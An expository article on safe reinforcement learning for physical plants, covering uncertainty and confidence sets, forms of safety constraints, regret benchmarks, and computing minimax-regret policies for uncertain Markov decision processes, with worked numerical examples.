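# Conservative and regret-bounded policies in safe reinforcement learning for physical control systems

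## How a controller learns on a physical plant

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by acting, measuring the results and adjusting. Engineers use it to produce controllers for physical systems such as cooling plants, walking robots and chemical reactors, often when nobody has a model of the equipment good enough to design the controller by hand. Because the program learns from actions whose results it cannot yet predict, training it on real equipment can overheat vessels, break gearboxes or injure people.

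Safe reinforcement learning studies how to learn without causing damage. Much of the field builds on two ideas, conservative policies and regret bounds. A conservative policy gives up some performance to stay acceptable under every model of the plant that might be true. A regret bound limits how much performance the learner loses relative to a stated benchmark. Both depend on how a controller learns and what it can find out while the plant is running.

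### The feedback loop

The plant is the physical system under control. At regular intervals, the controller reads the plant's state and sends an action. The next state depends on this action and on disturbances, which are outside influences the controller does not choose. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes such a loop for the chiller plants that cool the water in large buildings. The state is a list of 50 sensor readings, including temperatures and flow rates. The action is a list of 12 settings, such as target temperatures and which machines to run. Weather and the number of people indoors are disturbances. The loop repeats every five minutes.

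A policy is the rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. To compare policies, the designer assigns each step a number called the reward. For the chillers, the reward is minus the energy used in each five-minute step. The controller learns by searching for the policy with the largest expected total reward. Often the total discounts later rewards, r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, energy saved a hundred steps from now (a little over eight hours) counts for about 37% as much as energy saved now. This reward leaves out the plant's limits, so maximizing it alone would mean switching the chillers off. Luo and colleagues therefore kept constraints separate from the reward. The next section describes the kinds of constraint.

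A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state s and action, a probability distribution p(s′, r | s, action) over the next state and reward. The state must include everything about the past that matters for the future. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat this Markov property as a restriction on the choice of state rather than on the process. A single thermometer reading from a heated vat usually doesn't satisfy the property, because the same reading leads to different temperatures a minute later depending on whether the vat is warming or cooling. Adding the previous reading to the state helps. The sensor readings available in a real plant rarely satisfy the property completely. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not, and they describe heat exchangers that foul over months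 and thermometers that drift.

The plant includes everything the controller cannot change at will. A robot's motors and linkages are part of the plant, even though they are inside the robot. A building's management system is also part of the plant, and in the chiller work it could alter an unsafe action before that action reached the equipment.

An episode is a stretch of operation, such as a walking trial that ends when the robot falls, after which the system restarts from a fresh initial state. Sutton and Barto note that continuous process control has no natural episodes. This matters for safety because most learning methods rely on many restarts. A simulator is easy to restart and a fallen robot needs someone to pick it up, but a reactor that has run away may be impossible to restart.

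### A plant with one variable

A single equation is enough to show most of the difficulties:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

x is the temperature's deviation from its target in degrees, u is the heater or cooler command, and w is a disturbance of at most one degree in either direction, such as a draught or a change in the incoming material. The constant a describes the plant, and the controller does not know it. If a is between 0 and 1, a deviation shrinks without control. If a exceeds 1, the deviation grows, as in a vessel whose reaction gives off more heat the hotter it gets. With a = 1.4 and no control, a one-degree deviation grows to 5.38 degrees in five steps. Ho (2026) analyses this plant for the worst-case a and disturbances in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*.

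Anyone who knew a could control the plant easily. The command u = −a·x cancels the first term and leaves x(t+1) = w(t), which is never more than a degree off target. A controller that has only an estimate â sends u = −â·x instead, and the plant follows

x(t+1) = (a − â)·x(t) + w(t).

The two terms on the right represent different kinds of uncertainty. The disturbance w is noise ("aleatoric" uncertainty), which remains however long the controller runs. The error a − â reflects uncertainty about the model ("epistemic" uncertainty), which data can reduce. According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), model uncertainty is a reason to gather information or restrict operation, while noise can require a robust controller even after more data have come in. A controller that treats noise as model uncertainty keeps experimenting needlessly, while the opposite mistake leaves its model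 uncorrected.

### What one step reveals

A confidence set is the set of plant models still consistent with the data. For the one-variable plant, it is an interval of values of a. Since the disturbance is at most 1 in size, the true a must satisfy |x(t+1) − a·x(t) − u(t)| ≤ 1. If x(t) is nonzero, dividing by |x(t)| shows that a lies within 1/|x(t)| of (x(t+1) − u(t))/x(t), which is a window of width 2/|x(t)|. The new confidence set is the overlap of the old interval with this window. If x(t) = 0, x(t+1) doesn't depend on a, so the interval stays the same.

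Suppose the engineers initially know only that a lies between 0 and 2. Its true value is 1.4, but the controller bases its cancellation on the midpoint, a = 1, and so applies u = −x. The disturbance is 0.5. The table shows one step from each of four starting states.

| x(t) | x(t+1) | Window for a | Interval left for a | Largest possible deviation at t+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | none | 0 to 2 | 1 |
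| 0.1 | 0.54 | −3.6 to 16.4 | 0 to 2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 to 2.9 | 0.9 to 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.275 to 1.775 | 1.275 to 1.775 | 5 |

The last two columns show the problem with trial and error. The state that narrows the interval to a quarter of its width is also the one from which the plant could have landed five degrees off target. Near the target, the plant is safe but the controller learns nothing from the step. Ordinary reinforcement learning varies its commands at random and favours those that turned out well. Here, random commands become informative about a only after they have pushed x away from zero, and x multiplies any remaining error in â. As Ho points out, a disturbance can also move the state from 0 to 1 without revealing anything about a, so the first risky step may come before the controller has any information to act on.

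Further steps tighten the interval. At x = 2.1, the controller uses the new midpoint, 1.525, to calculate the cancelling input, u ≈ −3.20. If the next disturbance is −0.5, the state moves to about −0.76. The new window runs from 0.69 to 1.64, and it overlaps the previous interval from 1.275 to 1.64.

All of this depends on the disturbance staying within its assumed bound. If the disturbance in the last row of the table were −1.5, half a degree beyond the assumed maximum, the state would move to 0.1 and the window would become 0.775 to 1.275. The true value, 1.4, would then be outside the confidence set, and later updates could not restore it because they only remove values.

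A plant running smoothly is poor evidence that the model is right. In *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, Oveissi and Goel (2026) estimated six unknown parameters of a simulated plant driven by two sine waves. That input was too simple to separate the six, and the estimates never reached the true values, even though in theory the one-step prediction error still goes to zero. Adding random probing fixed this but disturbed the plant for as long as the probing lasted. Engineers call data rich enough to separate all the parameters "persistently exciting". In the one-variable plant, this means that the sum of x² over every stretch of some fixed length stays above a fixed positive number, but good control tends to shrink that sum.

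In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), Anuradha Annaswamy and Alexander Fradkov describe bursts of oscillation that can occur when controllers keep adjusting their own settings. In the one-variable plant, the command u = −k·x gives x(t+1) = (a − k)·x(t) + w(t), and with a = 1.4 any k between 0.4 and 2.4 keeps the deviation in check. While the plant is quiet, the data don't determine k, so small disturbances let it drift. If k reaches 2.4, the factor a − k is −1 and the deviation swings back and forth without shrinking. These swings give the controller the data it needs to correct k, and the plant calms down, after which the drift can begin again. Control engineers saw such "bursts" in the 1970s.

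Being cautious does not solve the problem either. Suppose the heater's strength b is unknown, with mean m and standard deviation s. The command that minimizes the expected squared deviation one step ahead is u = −a·x·m/(m² + s²). With m = 1 and s = 3, this is a tenth of the full correction. If the sign of b is so uncertain that m = 0, the command is zero. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out that, on a plant of this kind, the cautious controller may never act and never learn, however large x becomes.

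### Confidence sets for plants with many variables

The unknown in a real plant is usually a whole function f rather than one number. This function gives the next state for each pair z of state and action. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over such functions. The engineer supplies a prior guess of f and a kernel k(z, z′), which encodes how similar the engineer expects the plant's responses at z and z′ to be. The process then gives a prediction μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every z. If k(z, z) = 1 for every z and the noise variance is 0.25, one measurement at z cuts the variance there from 1 to 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2. The variance stays at 1 at any z′ where k(z, z′) = 0.

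The confidence set consists of all functions inside the band |f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β·σ(z). *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which the true plant lies inside the band at every z at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The noise must be Gaussian, and the engineer must know a bound B on how irregular the gap between the true plant and the prior guess can be. β depends directly on B, so setting B too low makes the band too narrow, much as a wrong noise bound invalidated the interval for a.

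Gaussian processes require a lot of computation when there are many variables and much data, so practitioners often use a model ensemble instead, which is several neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce, so their disagreement serves as a measure of the uncertainty due to lack of data. Each network can also estimate the noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) gives formulas that separate these two sources of uncertainty. If three networks predict deviations of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 degrees, each with noise variance 1, the variance due to disagreement is about 0.007 and nearly all the uncertainty is noise. If they predict 0, 2 and 4 degrees with the same noise, the variance due to disagreement is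 2.67 and most of the uncertainty comes from lack of data.

Ensembles have no theorem like the one for the Gaussian process, and their members can agree on a wrong answer. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested models that predict many steps ahead from camera images in four simulated tasks. Disagreement between the networks indicated single-step error well. Over long predictions, the predicted trajectory tended to drift back towards familiar situations, where the networks agreed, while the true plant would have gone elsewhere. Sometimes those situations were also the rewarding ones, so the model predicted more reward than the plant would deliver. Disagreement was more reliable in models built on directly measured quantities such as joint angles, where it rose with the error.

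### Where the learning happens

A controller can learn in a simulator, from logs of past operation, or on the plant itself. Simulation is the usual choice for robots. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation on hardware, with wear and repeated falls. A fall in a simulator does no damage, but training there also rewards any behaviour that exploits the simulator's errors. *Robotic World Model* (2025) reports that policies trained further on a learned simulator often became overoptimistic in this way and collided with things, on average more than 20 times per training process. The researchers ran that stage in simulation because a real robot would not have withstood it.

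Learning from logs puts no new strain on the plant, but the logs contain only what the old controller did. The chillers' rule-based controller was deterministic, and many of its settings never changed. Luo and colleagues found that networks trained on its records often predicted from the state alone, which gave small errors on the logs but was useless for choosing actions. The one-variable plant shows why. If the heater's strength b is also unknown and the old controller always sends u = −x, the logs reveal only the difference a − b. A plant with a = 1.4 and b = 1 produces the same records as one with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, though the first runs away when the heater is off and the second does not.

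Learning on the plant avoids both problems but brings back the danger. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk from scratch in about an hour of real movement. They had designed its body to withstand the wear of random exploration and to be easy to repair with 3D-printed parts. Few industrial plants are as durable or as easy to repair. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) cut the training time for a 12-kilogram robot to eight minutes, but note that every fall requires a person to intervene and can damage the hardware. In their simulations, a policy that set the joint angles directly reached 1.5 metres per second and fell several times while learning. A policy that could only adjust a built-in trot never fell, but it reached about half that speed.

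A controller can learn partly in simulation and partly on the physical plant. In *SHOES* (2026), a legged robot started with a policy trained in simulation, then adapted to wearing shoes over 30,000 steps on the real machine, with its exploration confined to a permitted region. Nobody had to intervene and nothing broke, which is encouraging but does not guarantee safety.

A controller must be safe throughout learning only if it learns on the plant. A policy trained in a simulator or from logs need only be safe by the time it is installed, since its earlier failures hurt no one. If it keeps learning after installation, it must be safe from the first step. For learning in episodes, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) tolerates poor performance during learning but requires the safety constraint to hold in every episode, including the first, when the controller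 has learned the least.

No method can meet that demand without some prior knowledge of the plant. If a could be any number, then for every command given at x = 1, some value of a would push the next temperature past any given limit. Vignola and colleagues therefore assume a starting confidence set small enough that at least one policy is safe for every model in it. Simulators and logs can supply such a set. Wendl and colleagues, for instance, combine a simulator's prediction with a bound on how far the real plant may depart from it. The safety of the first steps on the plant then depends on that bound, which someone has to justify before the new controller has run on the plant.

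## Stating the safety requirement and the performance target

Engineers who want to keep a vessel below 90 degrees must still decide how often the temperature may cross that limit, over what period, and whether crossings during learning count. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning mostly use four forms of requirement, and a controller can satisfy one of them while badly failing another. Designers must state the performance target just as precisely, because a controller's regret depends on what they compare it with.

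### A budget for expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c to each step, alongside the reward. The designer sets a budget d and looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward among those that satisfy

E[c(0) + γ·c(1) + γ²·c(2) + …] ≤ d.

The cost can be 1 for every step beyond a limit and 0 otherwise, or it can grow with the size of the excursion. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say this form is popular because it has the same structure as the reward. An algorithm can maximize reward minus λ times cost and raise λ whenever the policy exceeds the allowed cost. Fixing λ by hand is less reliable. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without dropping its base below 0.4 metres. A fixed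 penalty worked about as well as their constrained method, but only with the right weight. That weight varied from task to task, and they saw no way to choose it in advance.

The budget applies to an average over runs. If each step beyond the limit has an undiscounted cost of 1 and d = 1, two very different policies can meet the budget. The first crosses the limit for a single step in every run. The second stays within the limit in 99 runs out of 100 and spends 100 steps beyond it in the remaining run. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both meet the budget. If the controller acts ten times a second and the vessel bursts after ten seconds of overheating, only the first policy is acceptable. If any crossing bursts the vessel, the first policy bursts it in every run and the second in one run in 100.

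Averaging over the learning period hides violations too. Many algorithms come with a bound on the sum of (cost − budget) over all episodes, so an episode under budget offsets one over budget. With a budget of 10 and episodes that alternately cost 15 and 5, the sum after 100 episodes is zero, although half of them exceeded the budget. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, count only the overspending, which totals 250 in this example. They note that algorithms that adjust λ oscillate around the budget in practice, and that driving too carefully in one episode does not make up for a crash in the previous one.

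### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability of crossing the limit L. Applied to each step separately, it is

P(x(t) ≤ L) ≥ 1 − δ for every t.

A controller that acts 10 times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so a per-step δ of 0.001 permits 36 expected violations an hour. If violations are independent, the probability of at least one in 1,000 steps (100 seconds) is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. On a real plant they are rarely independent, since a vessel that is too hot now is usually still too hot a tenth of a second later. The 36 violations might be 36 separate crossings or one 3.6-second excursion, and the per-step constraint does not distinguish between them.

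The per-step form is convenient to calculate with because, for a linear plant with Gaussian disturbances in steady operation, it amounts to a cap on the standard deviation of the state. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) uses this equivalence. For δ = 0.001 the cap is L/3.09, which is 1.62 degrees for the one-variable plant with a = 1.4, a limit of 5 degrees and disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Under the command u = −k·x the variance settles at 1/(1 − (a − k)²), so k must lie between about 0.61 and 2.19, a narrower range than the 0.4 to 2.4 allowed by stability alone.

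A chance constraint over a whole run is much stricter:

P(x(t) ≤ L for all t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) requires the probability of at least one failure during a run to stay within a set tolerance from every permitted starting state. It meets this requirement by dividing the tolerance among the steps. This works because the probability of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the per-step probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. For example, a controller that acts ten times per second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so keeping the risk over that hour to 1% allows each step a failure probability of about 2.8 in 10 million. The sum counts a long stay in unsafe states once for every step it lasts, so the controller is often more cautious than required.

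An expected-cost budget can enforce the whole-run constraint by the same argument. If each violating step costs 1 and costs are not discounted, an expected cost of at most δ keeps the probability of any violation at or below δ. The converse does not hold, because the policy with one bad run in 100 meets a whole-run constraint of 1% but has an expected cost 100 times the corresponding budget of 0.01.

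The whole-run constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is sparse, so Mestres and colleagues trained their robots with a budget of this kind instead. They also discounted the cost, which weakens the link between budget and probability. With γ = 0.99 and a run of 500 steps, the length of their humanoid's ten-second episodes, a crossing at the last step counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. Their formula then gives a guarantee of only about 30% for a budget designed to keep the risk at 1%. A tighter budget restores the 1% but requires more caution early in the run.

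### A limit that holds for every disturbance

The strictest form contains no probability:

x(t) ≤ L for every t and every disturbance sequence in a bounded set W.

In the one-variable plant with disturbances of at most 1 degree, a limit of 5 degrees means that a·x + u must never exceed 4. In *Safe Control with Minimal Regret*, Martin, Furieri and colleagues (2022) computed a controller of this kind for a simulated, exactly known plant with three state variables, and none of 1,000 runs with random disturbances from the set crossed a limit. If the plant is unknown, the limit must also hold for every model in the confidence set. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) applies this requirement to linear plants, so that they stay within the limits while the algorithm learns.

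If the disturbance is unbounded, no controller can meet this requirement indefinitely. Even a controller that cancels the current state perfectly leaves x(t+1) = w(t). With Gaussian disturbances of standard deviation 1 degree and limits at ±5 degrees, it would still cross a limit about 180 times a year at 10 steps a second. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) therefore constrains the expected next state, a·x + u. This is equivalent to a hard limit on the state itself when disturbances are bounded, but with Gaussian disturbances the real temperature can still cross any limit.

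The table applies the four forms to one hour of operation at 10 steps a second.

| Requirement | What it permits | When published methods meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of at most 36 violating steps | Any number in one run, if the average over runs is at most 36 | Often only after learning; in every learning episode for Wendl and colleagues |
| Probability 0.001 at each step | 36 expected violating steps | At every step of learning for Hutchinson and colleagues |
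| Probability 0.001 over the run | Any number of violations, but in at most one run in 1,000 on average | During learning for Goodall, once the plant model is calibrated |
| Every disturbance in a bounded set | None while disturbances stay in the set | At every step, including learning, for some linear plants |

The form of a safety requirement does not determine whether it holds during training or only afterward. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues list many well-known budget algorithms with no proof of safety at any stage, and others whose proof applies only after learning converges. Methods that impose a limit at every step usually guarantee safety during training as well.

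### Regret and its benchmark

Let J(π) be the expected performance of policy π in one episode, and π* the benchmark policy. If the learner uses policies π₁ to π_N in turn, its cumulative regret is

R(N) = [J(π*) − J(π₁)] + … + [J(π*) − J(π_N)].

Simple regret is the gap J(π*) − J(π̂) for the policy π̂ that the learner returns at the end. Suppose one learner wastes 100 kilowatt-hours a day for ten days and then matches the benchmark, while another wastes 5 a day indefinitely. After 100 days, the first has a cumulative regret of 1,000 and a simple regret of 0, while the second has a cumulative regret of 500 and a simple regret of 5. Simple regret suits training in a simulator, where poor performance uses only computing time. Cumulative regret suits a working plant, where the owner pays for all the energy wasted during learning. Wendl and colleagues bound cumulative regret because earlier safe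 methods with guarantees on the final policy could perform arbitrarily badly while exploring.

Minimax regret is a criterion for choosing a policy when several plant models are possible. For each model m, let π*_m be its best policy. The regret of π under m is J_m(π*_m) − J_m(π), and the minimax-regret policy minimizes the largest regret over all the models. *Regret Optimal Control for Uncertain Stochastic Systems* (2023) applies this idea to a set of admissible plants and measures regret against a clairvoyant controller, which knows the disturbances in advance. Martin and colleagues use a similar benchmark but take the worst case over disturbances, for a single known plant.

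Each of these quantities depends on the benchmark. In a hypothetical cooling plant, the best policy that ignores the limits would use 100 kilowatt-hours an hour, the best policy that obeys them 120, the existing controller 150 and the learned controller 130. The learned controller's hourly regret is then 30 kilowatt-hours against the policy that ignores the limits, 10 against the policy that obeys them and −20 against the existing controller. Even a perfect safe controller would have a regret of 20 kilowatt-hours every hour against the policy that ignores the limits, so regret against that benchmark combines the extra energy used while learning with the extra energy needed to obey the limits. Hutchinson and colleagues avoid this by imposing the same chance constraints on the benchmark as on the learner.

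A benchmark can also be too easy to match. Earlier work on linear plants compared learners with the best safe controller of the form u = −K·x. Schiffer and Janson show that this benchmark can be weak. If the disturbances are unbounded, the only such controller that keeps the expected next state within fixed limits is the one that cancels every deviation completely, however much energy that takes. Their own benchmark applies a gentler correction and strengthens it only near the limit. For example, with a = 1.4, K = 0.9 and a limit of 4 on the expected next deviation, the controller responds to a deviation of 6 with the ordinary command, −5.4, which brings the expected next deviation to 3. At a deviation of 10, the ordinary command of −9 would bring it to 5, so the controller sends −10 to keep it at 4.

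Limits also complicate the clairvoyant benchmark. Martin and colleagues show that one clairvoyant controller is best for every disturbance sequence when there are no limits, but that there may be no such controller when limits apply. The designer must then choose between a benchmark that is best on average and one that is best in the worst case. In their simulation of a stable plant under Gaussian disturbances, the regret-minimizing controller had an 11% higher control cost than the safe controller designed for the best average. Under a sine-wave disturbance, the average-case controller's cost was 58% higher than the regret-minimizing controller's. On an unstable plant, the regret-minimizing controller's extra cost under Gaussian disturbances rose to 52%. These figures compare total cost over a run, and a low total can still include a high peak.

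### Three meanings of "conservative"

A method that is conservative about the model evaluates each action under the worst model in the confidence set. Finding that model is usually intractable, so Wendl and colleagues increase the predicted cost by a penalty proportional to the model's standard deviation.

"Conservative" can also mean no worse than a baseline controller. A typical condition requires the learner's total performance to stay above, say, 95% of what the baseline would have achieved. This limits how much performance the plant's owner loses during learning, but it does not ensure safety if the baseline crosses safety limits or if the performance measure leaves them out.

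For methods that learn from logs, "conservative" usually means cautious about actions missing from the data. The algorithm penalizes these actions because the logs contain no evidence of their results.

These meanings can conflict. Suppose the old controller of a reactor never needed full cooling, so the logs contain no example of it. An algorithm that penalizes actions missing from the logs will avoid full cooling even when the reactor is overheating. An algorithm that is pessimistic about the model may choose full cooling immediately if every model in the confidence set predicts that it will lower the temperature. The comparison with the baseline barely affects the decision, because a few minutes of full cooling hardly change a month's total performance.

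### Reading a published guarantee

A reader can work out what a theorem supports on a particular plant by listing the event it bounds, the probability, the period, the benchmark, the assumptions and who can check them. The table lists these for two theorems, except for who can check the assumptions, which is discussed after the table.

| | Hutchinson and colleagues | Wendl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
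| Event | The state or command crosses a linear limit | An episode's expected cost exceeds the budget |
| Probability | At most δ at each step, for each limit separately | At most δ |
| Period | Every step of a run longer than a stated minimum | Every learning episode |
| Benchmark | Best stable linear controller under the same constraints, with the plant known | Best policy within the budget, with the plant known |
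| Assumptions | Linear plant; Gaussian noise; a starting controller that is stable and meets the limits with a margin; a known bound on the size of the plant's coefficients | Gaussian noise; known bounds on how sharply and irregularly the plant responds; a starting policy that meets the budget for every model in the initial confidence set |

The symbol δ means different things in the two columns. For Hutchinson and colleagues, it is the permitted probability of crossing a limit at any one step. For Wendl and colleagues, it is the permitted probability that the guarantee itself fails, for instance because the confidence set misses the true plant. Even when the guarantee holds, the plant can cross limits as often as the budget allows. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual regret bound describes a single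 point of the distribution. If regret stays below 1,000 with probability 95%, the bound does not limit how large it becomes in the other 5% of cases.

The assumptions differ most in how they can be checked. A plant's engineers can compare the assumed noise with operating records, although those records contain few of the extremes that matter most. They may also have years of evidence that the starting controller keeps a margin. A bound on how irregularly the plant responds is harder to check and has to be argued from the physics, because no finite set of measurements can rule out a sharp change between two of them.

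Other conditions concern the algorithm, and its developers are best placed to check them. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method keeps any constraint violation small throughout training, provided that each update uses enough trial runs. If the constraint is a whole-run probability that must be estimated to within one percentage point, with at most a 5% chance of failure over 1,000 updates, their formula requires about 226,000 runs per update just to estimate the constraint, and more to estimate how it changes with the policy's parameters. They report that their experiments met neither the required number of runs nor the condition on step size, and that they have no tight bound on the bias of their estimates. The trained policies nevertheless worked on a real humanoid and a small drone, so the evidence for those two robots comes from the experiments rather than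 the theorem.

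## Choosing a controller when several plant models are possible

Designers rarely know a plant exactly before a new controller runs on it. A heat exchanger may be clean or fouled, and a spring may be 20% stiffer than its nominal value. An uncertain Markov decision process represents this uncertainty as a set of Markov decision processes with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities, rewards or both. One of these processes describes the true plant, and the designers must choose a single fixed policy without knowing which one.

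### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose the plant follows model A, B or C, and the designers have three candidate policies. The table gives each policy's expected return and, in brackets, its regret, which is the difference between that return and the best return in the same column.

| Policy | Model A | Model B | Model C | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 (50) | 50 (30) | 50 (0) | 50 | 50 |
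| Bold | 100 (0) | 80 (0) | 20 (30) | 20 | 30 |
| Middle | 85 (15) | 70 (10) | 40 (10) | 40 | 15 |

Maximin selects the cautious policy, whose return is at least 50 under every model. Minimax regret selects the middle policy, whose return is at most 15 below that of the best policy for the true model. The cautious policy's return is 10 higher than the middle policy's in model C, but 35 lower in model A and 20 lower in model B.

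Middle is not the best policy in any of the three models, so designers who compare only policies that are optimal for some model would miss it and choose bold, which has a worst regret of 30. Maximizing the average return over the three models also leads to bold, by 66.7 to 65.

Randomizing can lower the worst expected regret a little further. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013) note in *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that the optimal policy is in general randomized. Choosing middle with probability 6/7 and bold with probability 1/7 gives an expected regret of about 12.9 in models A and C and 8.6 in B. The improvement is only on average, because if the true model is C, there is still a 1/7 chance of installing bold and incurring a regret of 30.

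### Excluding unsafe policies first

Now suppose that the bold and middle policies overheat the vessel in model C. The numbers in the table don't change, so the middle policy is still the minimax-regret choice. The designers must therefore remove every policy that breaches a limit in any model before comparing regrets. Only the cautious policy remains, with a worst regret of 50.

They must also restate the benchmark. The regret of 50 is the difference between the cautious and bold policies in model A, where the bold policy is safe, so it measures the performance lost by not knowing that the plant is A. Data that ruled out model C would make the bold policy admissible and recover that loss. The cautious policy has no regret relative to the best policy that is safe in all three models.

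Including a policy that breaches a limit in the benchmark can change which policy minimax regret picks. Suppose that bold and middle are safe after all, but a fourth policy, reckless, returns 95 in model C by overheating the vessel and so may not be installed. It does no better than the others in A and B. If reckless counts towards the benchmark, the worst regrets become 50 for cautious, 75 for bold and 55 for middle, so minimax regret picks cautious instead of middle.

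A controller may still enter a dangerous state if the cost function only penalizes that state, so a penalty does not replace a limit. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) planned routes for an underwater glider. The cost was 0.8 to 1 for each grid cell the glider entered, plus 3 if the cell was shallow and had a strong current. A policy that minimizes this cost will enter one such cell to avoid a detour that adds four ordinary cells.

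### Computing one policy for linked models

A table is enough to choose among three policies. Real policies assign an action to every state, so 10 states with 4 actions each allow about a million deterministic policies. The difficulty of searching them depends largely on whether the uncertain parameters are linked.

Rigter and colleagues point out that treating uncertain parameters as independent makes maximin policies even more conservative, because every parameter can take its worst value at once. For example, a plant needs cooling for two hours. Unit X or a backup can serve the first hour, and unit Y or the backup can serve the second. Exactly one of X and Y is fouled. For an hour of cooling, a clean unit uses 2 kilowatt-hours, a fouled one 10, and the backup 7. Running X and then Y uses 12 kilowatt-hours whichever unit is fouled, while running the backup twice uses 14. If the units are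 treated as independent, both can be fouled, so the worst case for X and Y rises to 20 and the maximin policy is to run the backup for both hours.

Ahmed and colleagues keep the links by sampling complete models. They compute the best value v*(q) of each sampled model q, then minimize a number r subject to

r ≥ v*(q) − v(q, π) for every q.

For each state, action and time, the problem has a variable that is 1 if the policy takes that action and 0 otherwise. This makes it a mixed-integer program, an optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. The value of a state involves the product of this variable and the value of the action. Solvers need linear constraints, so the program replaces each product with inequalities containing a constant so large that they hold automatically for actions not taken.

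For randomized policies, the 0 or 1 becomes a probability p. The program rewrites the product p·v as ((p + v)/2)² − ((p − v)/2)² and approximates each square by straight segments. With four actions and γ = 0.9, the error in the regret is at most 0.1 if the square rises by 0.01 over each segment.

The program becomes slow as the number of models and states grows, so Ahmed and colleagues also propose cumulative expected regret, a measure that is faster to compute. For each action, it counts only the immediate reward lost compared with the best action available in that state. Suppose servicing a pump costs 3 and running it unserviced costs 1. In the next period, a serviced pump costs 1, while an unserviced one breaks down and costs 10 to repair. Skipping the service costs 11 in total instead of 4, a regret of 7. Cumulative expected regret assigns 2 to the service and 0 to skipping it. It also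 assigns 0 to the repair, since a broken pump leaves no cheaper option. The two measures agree when every state offers the same best immediate reward. In the three problems that Rigter and colleagues tested, policies chosen using cumulative expected regret had high regret.

Their own method charges each action for its long-term consequences. In a given model, an action's charge is

cost now + best possible cost afterwards − best possible cost from the current state.

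When the charges are added up over a run, the intermediate terms cancel and the expected total equals the regret. In the cooling example, if X is fouled, the best plan is to run the backup and then Y, for a total of 9. The charge for running X is 10 + 2 − 9 = 3 and the charge for then running Y is 0, so the charges add up to the regret of 12 − 9 = 3. The algorithm first solves each model separately. It then goes through the states repeatedly until the values converge. In each state, it chooses the action for which the charge plus the expected later regret is smallest in the worst case.

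This calculation is exact if the uncertainties are independent. If they are linked, the calculation can allow X to be fouled in the first hour and Y in the second, which gives a regret of 6 instead of 3. Rigter and colleagues prove that such an estimate is never too low and bound how far it can be too high. The bound is loose, allowing an error of 36 in the cooling example, where the actual error is 3. To reduce the error, they let the model change only every n steps, but the computation required rises steeply with n. With n = 2, the calculated regret in the cooling example is 3, which is correct.

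Memory is also useful when the models are linked. If X uses only 2 kilowatt-hours in the first hour, X is clean, so Y must be fouled and the backup is better for the second hour. The policies in Rigter and colleagues' method can track only how many steps have passed in the current block of n steps. With larger n, their worst-case regret was still lower than that of the best memoryless policies from the mixed-integer program.

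### A hardness proof and an exact search

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that finding the best deterministic, memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. They show that a fast algorithm for this problem could also quickly solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula such as (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or d) can be made true.

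In the construction, each state corresponds to a variable, and the action taken there sets it to true or false. Each clause has its own model, in which a run earns 1 as soon as a setting satisfies the clause and 0 if none does. Any clause is easy to satisfy alone, so the best return is 1 in every model, but it is hard to find one policy that achieves this in all of them. A policy has zero regret in every model exactly when its settings satisfy all the clauses together. Such a policy also has a worst-case return of 1, so the same construction shows that maximin is hard for linked models.

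Their exact algorithm, KAPS, searches a tree of partly specified policies. Each branch forces or forbids some action in some state, and KAPS solves every model separately under those restrictions. If the restrictions cause a loss in any one model that is at least as large as the worst regret of the best complete policy found so far, no policy in the branch can improve on that policy, so KAPS discards the branch.

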